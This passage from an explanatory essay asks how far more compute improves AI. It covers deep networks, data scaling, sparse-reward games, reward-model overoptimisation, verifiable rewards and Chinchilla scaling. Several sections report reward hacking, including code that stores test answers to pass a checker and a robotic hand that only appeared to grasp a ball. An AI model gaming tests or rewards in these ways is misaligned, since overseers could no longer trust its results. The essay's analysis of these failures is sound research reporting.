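Unlike the exclusive-or problem, a vanishing gradient doesn't make a solution impossible. It mostly makes a deep network slower to train, because a program could in principle compensate for the weak gradient by training for much longer. But training a million times longer wasn't feasible, and better methods needed almost no extra computation.

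The first of the new training methods arrived in 2006, when researchers began to train each layer separately on unlabelled data before training the whole network. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) wrote that nobody seemed to have trained deep networks successfully before then, and that every success since had used a new training method or a new way of choosing the starting weights. Convolutional networks, which reuse the same few weights across an image, were an exception, since they had been trained successfully before 2006. Glorot and Bengio also found that the sigmoid was a poor choice of unit.

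Their own remedy was to scale the starting weights to the size of each layer. If a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with variance v, it multiplies the variance of the signal by about nv, so the signal neither fades nor explodes if nv is close to 1. *Parameter initialization*, a set of course slides by Fleuret, reproduces one of their results. A five-layer network with the new starting weights misclassified 50.47% of test images, compared with 59.47% for a support vector machine, the leading rival method, trained on the same 100,000 examples.

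Rectified linear units were an even simpler change. They output x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so their slope is 1 for any positive input. In 2011, *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, by Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, reported that networks built from these units could reach their best performance without layer-by-layer training if they had plenty of labelled data.

### A thousand times more text

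Researchers also underestimated how much data could help. In 2001, people who built language programs usually trained them on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions were available online. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained four standard learning methods on up to a billion words to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by roughly the same amount, and none of the methods had levelled off at a billion words.

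A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, compares the effect of more data with that of better algorithms. The worst method did better with about 20 million words than the best did with one million. The ranking also changed with the amount of data. A very simple method that mostly counted neighbouring words was among the best with a million words and the worst with a billion. Years of comparing algorithms on small datasets had therefore revealed little about which would do best on large ones.

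The companion paper also includes a graph that stops at a million words, where the accuracy of one leading method seems to level off. Accuracy kept improving up to a billion words, but a reader could easily conclude from the graph that more text would add little.

The evidence about neural networks is indirect, because one of these methods was a perceptron but none was a deep network. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of data from that of compute, because learning from more text takes more processing. One method in the companion study could not run on more than 100 million words. Still, computers in 2001 could handle a billion words with simple methods, and researchers in this area had not tried this.

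Banko and Brill were lucky that nobody had to label their data by hand, because any well-edited text shows which word is correct. When they let programs label the extra text instead, accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% as they added up to 100 million words, but fell to 95.9% at 500 million. With a billion correctly labelled words, it reached 98.8%. They estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection by hand would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million.

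### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

The best evidence that neural networks lacked computing power comes from handwritten digit recognition. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues asked whether big networks with several layers failed because of backpropagation or just needed more training. They used ordinary backpropagation, with no layer-by-layer training and no design specialised for images. They ran it on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip made for video games, which was about 40 times as fast as a standard processor for this training.

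| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Errors on 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 49 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 46 |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 41 |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 35 |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 44 |

The best network made 35 errors, beating the previous records of 39 and 40, which more complicated methods had set. A difference of four errors could easily be chance, so the result is better evidence that plain networks had matched those methods than that they had surpassed them. A plain network from 2003, with a single hidden layer of 800 units, had made 70 errors, and that larger gap is more informative. A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), combined several GPU-trained networks and beat every published method.

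The same experiment would have been impractical a decade earlier. At a fortieth of the speed, it would have taken about 190 days instead of 114.5 hours. Cireşan and colleagues note that processors were at least another 20 times slower in the 1990s, when researchers first tried networks on these digits, so the experiment would have taken about ten years then.

Their network was a little less plain than it sounds, because its units and starting weights avoided the vanishing gradient. The units used a stretched S-curve with a maximum slope of 1.14, and the starting weights were spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives a variance of about 0.00083. In a layer of 1,000 units, nv is then 0.83, so early in training each layer multiplies the typical gradient by about 1.14 × √0.83, or 1.04. With sigmoid units and the same weights, the factor would be 0.23, and nine such layers would leave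 less than two millionths of the gradient. But Cireşan's team took their S-curve from a paper published in 1998, so researchers had a good enough method for twelve years before anyone showed what it could do with this much computing.

The network also needed more data than the 60,000 original images. Before each pass, the program slightly stretched, slanted or rotated every image, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. In effect, the experimenters used compute to produce data, but they had to know which changes would not turn one digit into another. The program rotated 1s and 7s less than other digits because 1s and 7s look alike. Distorting a photograph of a cat only produces another photograph of the same cat, which is much less help to a program that has to recognise a thousand kinds of object.

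### ImageNet and the 2012 result

Most early sets of labelled photographs contained tens of thousands of images. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built ImageNet from over 15 million images on the web, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them. An annual contest used about 1.2 million of these images, sorted into 1,000 categories. A program's answer counted as wrong if the right label was not among its top five guesses.

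*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the entry that won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error rate of 18.2%, so most of the lead didn't depend on averaging or extra data. That network had eight layers and 60 million parameters, and took five to six days to train on two gaming GPUs.

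Krizhevsky and colleagues changed compute, data and methods together, but some of their smaller tests give an idea of what each contributed:

- A network with half as many feature detectors in its convolutional layers, trained on one GPU, had an error rate 1.2 percentage points higher.
- Without cropping and mirroring the images to make more examples, the network overfitted so badly that they would have had to use a much smaller one.
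- In a small test network, rectified linear units reached the same training error six times as fast as S-shaped units. At that rate, the full training run would have taken about a month.

The last of these was an improvement in method that saved compute. Another, called dropout, switched off half the units at random in each training step, which reduced overfitting but roughly doubled the number of steps needed. Better methods could therefore make up for a shortage of compute or data, sometimes by using more of the other.

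The experimenters' explanation is not entirely consistent. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint, they wrote that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation", but in the epilogue they called the labelled dataset the essential missing ingredient. The epilogue's explanation seems right for photographs, at least by 2012, because a single laboratory could buy the GPUs in a shop, while labelling ImageNet had taken a huge effort.

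### When extra layers made networks worse

With large datasets and fast GPUs available, researchers tried to make networks deeper. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that beyond a certain depth, adding layers made networks less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, a plain network with 56 layers had a higher error than one with 20. The deeper network had a higher error even on the pictures it had trained on, so overfitting was not the cause.

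This is strange because the deeper network could match the shallower one by using the same weights in its first 20 layers and passing their output unchanged through the other 36. Its best possible training error is therefore at least as low, but the training method failed to find weights that good.

He and colleagues fixed this with skip connections. In a plain network, a block of layers turns its input x into some output F(x). A skip connection adds the input back, so the block outputs F(x) + x. To pass the input along unchanged, the block now only has to learn F(x) = 0, which is easy because it can shrink its weights towards zero. The additions require almost no extra calculation, so the experimenters could compare the two designs at the same cost. On ImageNet, measured by the top guess alone, the results were:

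| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications and additions per image | 1.8 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Error, plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Error, with skip connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

Doubling the compute slightly increased the plain network's error, but with skip connections it lowered the error by almost three percentage points. Training the plain networks for three times as many steps did not remove the problem. A 34-layer network with skip connections also beat VGG-16, an earlier 16-layer design that had an error of 28.07% and needed more than four times as much calculation per image.

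Vanishing gradients were probably not the cause. The plain networks used batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network, and their gradients stayed at a healthy size. Kaiming He and colleagues guessed that very deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, but left the reason for later work.

They then kept adding layers until they reached another limit. On CIFAR-10, the error with skip connections fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.43% at 110, then rose to 7.93% at 1,202. The largest network got nearly every training picture right, so the skip connections had removed the training problem. The experimenters blamed overfitting, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, too few for a network that size.

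### Hinton's list of causes

Looking back in his lecture, Hinton says that neural networks worked poorly in the 1990s because computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, the networks were too small, and the starting weights were usually so small that the gradients died out. He says researchers at the time blamed backpropagation itself, because they thought it could not make good use of many layers.

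The experiments roughly support his numbers. For this work, the GPU Cireşan's team used was about 800 times as fast as late-1990s processors, and the gap with early-1990s processors would be larger. The ImageNet contest had between 20 and about 100 times as many pictures as typical earlier collections, so "hundreds" may be a little high.

Hinton concludes that the limit was practical, not theoretical. He illustrates this with a 1995 bet between two Bell Labs researchers. Larry Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big networks worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big networks trained with backpropagation. Both were wrong, and networks succeeded without the theory.

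But some practical limits are also limits of method, including the starting weights on Hinton's own list. A later experiment suggests that better methods could have made a small network much more accurate. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the zip code reader that Bell Labs trained in 1989. According to Siji Weekly's *深度神经网络*, which summarises the work, adding modern techniques such as dropout and distorted training images cut the test error by 60%. Karpathy's version also trained about 3,000 times as fast as the original, so he could try one technique after another in the time the Bell Labs team needed for a single run. Slow machines may therefore have delayed the development of better methods as well.

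### Hooker's hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. In her view, neural networks lacked the right kind of computer as well as a fast enough one. Training them consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which involves many small, independent calculations. A GPU does many of these at once, while an ordinary processor works through instructions largely in sequence and repeatedly waits for data from memory. Hooker gives the example of a network that Google trained on 16,000 processor cores in 2012. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

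Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but sales were too low to pay for new versions. GPUs had millions of gamers as customers, but they were hard to use for other work. Cireşan and colleagues explain that until 2007, researchers had to express their calculations as graphics operations to run them on a GPU. That year the chipmaker Nvidia released a more general programming language for its chips.

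Some of Hooker's history is doubtful. She counts the Connection Machine among the computers designed for logic programming and poorly suited to neural networks. In an interview for Web of Stories, one of the people behind the machine says researchers did use it for neural networks but it was thousands of times too slow, which would make speed the main problem.

The hardware may also account for less of the delay than Hooker suggests when she describes three lost decades. Cireşan's team estimated that computing power per euro grew 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. At that rate, a 40-fold advantage from GPUs equals about five to eight years of ordinary progress. Without GPUs, a similar result on digits would probably have come later in the 2010s. This rough estimate assumes that ordinary processors would have kept improving at the same pace and that networks could have used the improvement.

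Hooker admits that it is hard to test whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her best recent example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that suit standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips designed for transformers, the networks behind most language models, might hold back alternatives such as text diffusion. In both examples, the total amount of computing power is a poor guide to how much of it a new idea can use.

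### How much of the delay compute explains

It can be proved that more compute would not have helped the perceptron with exclusive-or, but nobody is known to have spent much more compute on perceptrons in the following decades. Plain networks in 2015 are an actual case of compute failing, and an unusually clean one. Kaiming He and colleagues increased the compute, saw the error rise, and then made the extra compute useful by changing only one thing, the addition of shortcut connections between layers.

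The disappointing results of neural networks between 1986 and 2012 are only partly an example of computing power failing to improve AI, because computing power was one of the things missing. A laboratory with a 2010 graphics card in 1990 could probably have built an excellent digit reader, once it had found suitable starting weights. It would still have struggled to recognise ordinary photographs, because nobody had labelled a million of them.

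## What happens when the objective is wrong?

More compute mostly makes a program better at the objective it has, so it may help little if that objective is wrong. Labelling a million photographs took so much work that a team at Google tried to train a network without labels. The team had far more computing power than most laboratories, and the network learned to respond to faces and cats, but its objective was only loosely connected to recognising objects. Compute can also go to waste when a program almost never receives a reward, or when it optimises a measure of success that stops matching the real goal.

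### Google's network for unlabelled video

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011; presented at a conference in 2012) describes a network with about a billion parameters. The network trained for three days on 16,000 processor cores, using unlabeled still frames from ten million YouTube videos. It was an autoencoder, which turns an image into a set of features and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Training reduced the difference between the original and the copy, plus a penalty for using many features at once.

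The researchers then looked for single units that responded to faces. The best one told faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, while answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%. When they removed frames with faces from the training set, the best unit reached only 72.5%, so the network had learned something about faces from the videos. They also found units for cats and human bodies, but they needed labelled pictures to find any of these units.

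The team trained the network further with labels to sort ImageNet pictures into 22,000 categories. It reached 15.8% accuracy, up from the previous record of 9.3%. The same network reached 13.6% when it started from random weights and learned from the labels alone, so about two-thirds of the improvement over the old record did not depend on the unlabelled training.

In the same year, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network, trained with labels from the start, scored about 82% in the ImageNet contest. The scores are not comparable because the contest had 1,000 categories instead of 22,000 and allowed five guesses instead of one. The hardware difference is clearer. *TensorFlow* (2016), a paper on Google's later machine-learning software, contrasts the 16,000 cores running for three days with two GPUs running for six days.

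The autoencoder's objective helps explain why so much compute achieved so little. It counts errors in every part of the picture, so if a cat fills a tenth of the frame, most of the score may depend on the carpet and wall behind it. The network can then improve its score by reproducing the carpet more accurately. A network trained with labels is scored only on whether it identifies the cat.

A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment on three servers with four GPUs each. (That is more hardware than in Hooker's version of the story, but still very little.) The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's equipment at around $1 million and that of the new system at around $20,000. With compute now so cheap, Coates and colleagues also trained a network about six times as large, on 16 servers. Its best units were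 worse at recognising all three kinds of object:

| Object | Guessing | 1.8 billion parameters | 11.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The larger network also used filters of a different size, and the researchers had not tuned it much, so the objective may not have caused the whole decline. They found more direct evidence of a problem with the objective when they adjusted all the network's stages together, instead of training them one at a time as they normally did. The network did better on its objective but no better at recognising objects.

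Language models also learn from unlabelled data, by predicting the next token, and they benefit greatly from more compute, so the lack of labels was not a problem in itself. Predicting the next token in "17 + 25 =" is much easier for a model that can add, so getting better at the objective tends to improve useful skills. Copying pixels depends much less on knowing what a cat is.

### Rewards that almost never arrive

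In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The reward can match the goal perfectly and still be useless if the program almost never receives it. Suppose a game requires 20 correct choices in a row, each from four options. Any mistake ends the game, and only the last choice earns a point. A program that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/4)^20, or about 10^-12. Making a thousand attempts instead of one raises its chance of succeeding at least once to only about 10^-9. Until it succeeds, every attempt scores zero, so the program can't learn which choices were good.

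Now suppose the program saves its position after each correct choice and starts each attempt from a saved position picked at random. When it has k positions to pick from, including the start, it picks the furthest one with probability 1/k and then chooses correctly with probability 1/4, so the next advance takes 4k attempts on average. Adding these up from k = 1 to k = 20 gives 840 attempts instead of about a trillion, even though the program still makes every choice at random.

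The Atari video game Montezuma's Revenge is an example of sparse rewards. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), a player has to make precise sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested DQN, an early program that combined reinforcement learning with a deep neural network, on the game. Its average score was 0.2 after 10 million and 50 million frames, and 0.0 after 100 million and 200 million. At 60 frames per second, 200 million frames is more than a month of continuous play.

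DQN occasionally found a reward, but not often enough to learn to get it reliably. In another game, Pitfall, random play is more likely to lose points than gain them, so many simple programs learned to stand still.

A much better learning method with a hundred times as much experience did not solve the problem either. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program trained on 20 billion frames. Its median score across 57 Atari games was about 20 times that of human testers, but it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

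In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues solved the game with Go-Explore, a program that uses saved positions much like those in the example. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, treating similar-looking screens as the same situation. It picks a situation from the archive, restores the game to that point and takes random actions from there. It adds each new situation it reaches to the archive, along with the route. In a second stage, a neural network learns from the best routes how to play reliably even when the game sometimes repeats an earlier action at random.

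Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for the average human and 11,618 for the best earlier program. When the researchers described situations by room, position, level and keys instead of by how the screen looked, the average rose to about 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

Ecoffet's team made a better-controlled comparison with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it received a reward only at the end. A standard learning method found no reward in a billion frames. A method that gave a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations also found none, even though it used the same description of situations as Go-Explore and ran for 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's first stage. After the second stage, Go-Explore put the object on the right shelf 99% of the time.

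This version of Go-Explore needs a simulator, because nobody can instantly return a real robot to an earlier moment. It also needs a lot of compute, and the second stage took so much that the researchers used it on only eleven Atari games. But compute now improved the score, because the program had rewards to learn from.

### When the proxy and the goal separate

When rewards are rare, developers can also reward the program for apparent progress. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. Rewarding the robot for getting closer gives it much more frequent feedback than rewarding it only for reaching the machine, but may lead it into a dead end. Other frequent rewards may teach it to knock over furniture on the way.

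Developers of language models face a similar problem, because people can't rate every answer during training. Developers instead ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and its scores can diverge from that judgement if training goes too far.

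Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons.

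The researchers optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers, which takes n times as much inference compute as writing one, and a program keeps the answer with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model to write answers with higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

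Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the model's answers have moved from what it would originally have produced. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold scores are

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α reflects the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak. It is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. At twice its peak distance, best-of-n sampling has lost the entire gain.

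The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are made-up values, to show what this means for compute.

| Answers per question (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Sampling ten answers gives most of the possible gain. After the peak, scores fall slowly as compute increases, because d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it predicted scores well for up to 60,000.

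Ordinary noise in the proxy would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average, however far optimisation goes. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation finds answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after answers have become too long.

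One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge but which had a gold score of −0.34. Single questions don't follow the average curve closely, though. With 30,000 answers, the proxy picked a pothole, which the gold model also scored higher than the sponge.

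Larger proxy models and more data both postponed the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially, so the extra training compute helped only when it came with more data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the data limit the gain. They assume that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain can't exceed

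σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The second term in the brackets has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and about 2pM of those are relevant. The learner knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of the answers it knows, and the best of m random draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 ln m) above average.

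Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. More data can, but very slowly. If p stays the same, doubling the limit requires quadrupling the logarithm, which means raising the number of relevant answers to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold score grew about as slowly as predicted. A curve based on √(ln M) fitted far better than a straight line, but for the smallest proxies it fitted hardly better than one based on ln M, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. These experiments also used a large reward model in place of people. Aouad and colleagues add that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in training methods without a separate reward model. Combining several reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate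 it.

### Rewards that a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so developers don't need a reward model. The language model writes several solutions to each problem, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Under the usual rule, given in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the checker can run the program on a set of tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of training as central to the reasoning models of 2024–2026, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it doesn't require human feedback, and that DeepSeek's model developed its reasoning patterns during training without anyone programming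 them in.

With this training, more compute makes the model more capable because each attempt provides new information and uses few resources. A check on the answer to a sum also stays accurate however much the model changes, whereas a reward model becomes less reliable as the answers become less like those it was trained on.

Rewards would still be too rare if the model began with random guesses. But a model that has learned from a lot of human text already solves some problems some of the time. If it solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95^16) of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If its chance per attempt is 10^-12, as in the game with 20 choices, even a billion attempts will almost certainly all fail. Earlier training on text therefore made much of the later compute useful.

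Checkable rewards can still be hacked when the task is writing code, so *ReLaX* (2025) is too optimistic there in crediting them with avoiding the reward hacking found in preference-based training. If a checker tests a sorting program on three lists, a program that just stores the three sorted lists will pass. More tests make this kind of cheating harder, but passing a finite set of tests is still a proxy for being correct.

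A correct final answer also reveals little about how the model reached it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answer depended on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at different points, and tested whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. The results suggest that rewarding correct answers is not enough to ensure that the answer depends on the reasoning or can be worked out from it.

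### New abilities or better reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether checkable rewards teach a model to solve new problems or only make it more reliable at problems it could already solve. They often study this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), an earlier study, Limit-of-RLVR, found that standard training often improves pass@1 but not pass@k for large k, which it sometimes lowers.

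Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers it to zero on B, because the model no longer uses the approach that occasionally solved it.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@200 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 99% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once. Someone who can check 200 answers would do better with the original.

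In a 2026 paper cited by *G3PO* (2026), Wen, Liu and colleagues argue that this training does encourage correct reasoning. One problem with pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 99, a model that guesses at random has an 87% chance of being right at least once in 200 attempts. The original model's high score may therefore exaggerate what it can do.

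The disagreement is also partly about what counts as an ability. A model that needs 200 attempts to solve a problem can solve it in practice only if a checker can identify the correct attempt. Without a checker, raising the success rate from 2% to 90% is about as valuable as a new ability. Even with a checker, the higher success rate greatly reduces the inference compute needed.

Both sides have to deal with problems that the original model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* explains that standard training gets no useful signal from these problems, because there is no successful attempt to reinforce. DQN had the same difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge. The paper argues that training needs some outside structure for these problems, and that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can expand what a model can solve. If so,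 the limit that Limit-of-RLVR found applies to one training method rather than to checkable rewards in general.

### Tasks without a checker

No simple program can tell whether an essay is persuasive or a business plan is sound. Much less is known about turning compute into progress on such tasks than on tasks a program can check. Some researchers try to extend the use of automatic checking. *G3PO* combines checkable rewards with preferences, and it cites a medical model whose training rewards each reasoning step that agrees with clinical guidelines.

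Where developers still rely on reward models, they can collect new comparisons during training, so that the reward model learns from the kind of answers the language model now gives. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with new feedback in each, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to ten would therefore add as much as going from ten to a hundred. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. The method also requires people to keep judging answers, and extra compute can't replace those judgements.

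Those judgements can be wrong as well. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Their own experiment could not include such errors because it treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition.

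## Have language models stalled despite more compute?

Language models have not stalled since 2020, although some ways of using more compute to improve them stopped working for a while. For about two years, developers made models larger without training them on much more text, and gained little from the extra size. Scores on one well-known set of puzzles hardly moved while developers scaled up models more than 10,000-fold. In both cases, progress resumed once developers changed something other than model size.

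### Larger models with the same amount of text

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, doubling the model's size means halving the text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any new compute into size. Ten times the compute would go into a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. The largest models of the next two years fitted this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

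Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 smaller models and found that size and text should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. One of their three methods was to fit a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict the next word perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The table applies them to three real models and an imaginary one of infinite size.

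| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations (6ND) | Size penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Megatron-Turing | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.991 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Infinitely large | ∞ | 300 billion | ∞ | 0 | 0.251 | 1.941 |

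Gopher's shortage of text raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, about five times as much as its shortage of parameters did. Megatron-Turing used about 70% more compute than Gopher for a predicted reduction in loss of only 0.002, which is close to a plateau. Even an infinitely large model trained on as little text as Gopher would not quite have matched Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained to test whether a smaller model with more text would do better.

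Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also beat Megatron-Turing on three of the four common-sense tests for which both had scores. Training Chinchilla used about the same compute as training Gopher, so more compute can't explain the difference in their scores. However, Chinchilla also had a slightly different training method and mix of text, and Hoffmann and colleagues could afford only this one comparison at full scale.

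They attribute part of the earlier mistake to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower the learning rate over the course of a run, and the loss is best when the rate reaches its minimum just as the text runs out. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its models and took some measurements partway through training. This made training on less text look worse than it would have with a schedule of the right length, which helped produce the advice to favour model size. The plateau in the table came from following a scaling law fitted to flawed measurements.

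The corrected law also had errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published graph and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. One of Chinchilla's developers later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding b to two decimal places had also made the original fit worse.

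A simple check shows that the new constants are better. At the ideal split of a budget, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as giving up 1% of the text raises it, so a times the size penalty should equal b times the text penalty. For Chinchilla, the new constants give 0.028 for both products. The old ones give 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that Chinchilla had far too little text. The old formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's other two methods and Chinchilla's own design were close to 20.

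With the new constants, the predicted loss is 2.00 for Gopher, 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.95 for the infinitely large model. This contradicts the claim that no amount of size could make up for the missing text, since a large enough model could have beaten Chinchilla. But matching Chinchilla with 300 billion tokens would take about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. The conclusion that Gopher was too large for its text still holds.

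*Agentic Large Language Models* points out that twenty tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on much more text, because it needs less compute to produce each answer.

### Reports of a wall

In November 2024, Time collected reports that larger training runs were no longer producing the expected gains. OpenAI's unreleased model Orion had fallen short of expectations in internal tests, and Reuters and Bloomberg had described diminishing returns at several companies. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that the gains from bigger models had plateaued, and the AI critic Gary Marcus said the field had hit a wall. Anthropic said it had seen no "signs of deviations from scaling laws", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that there was no wall.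 Everyone quoted had a stake in the answer, including Sutskever, whose new company had less computing power than its rivals.

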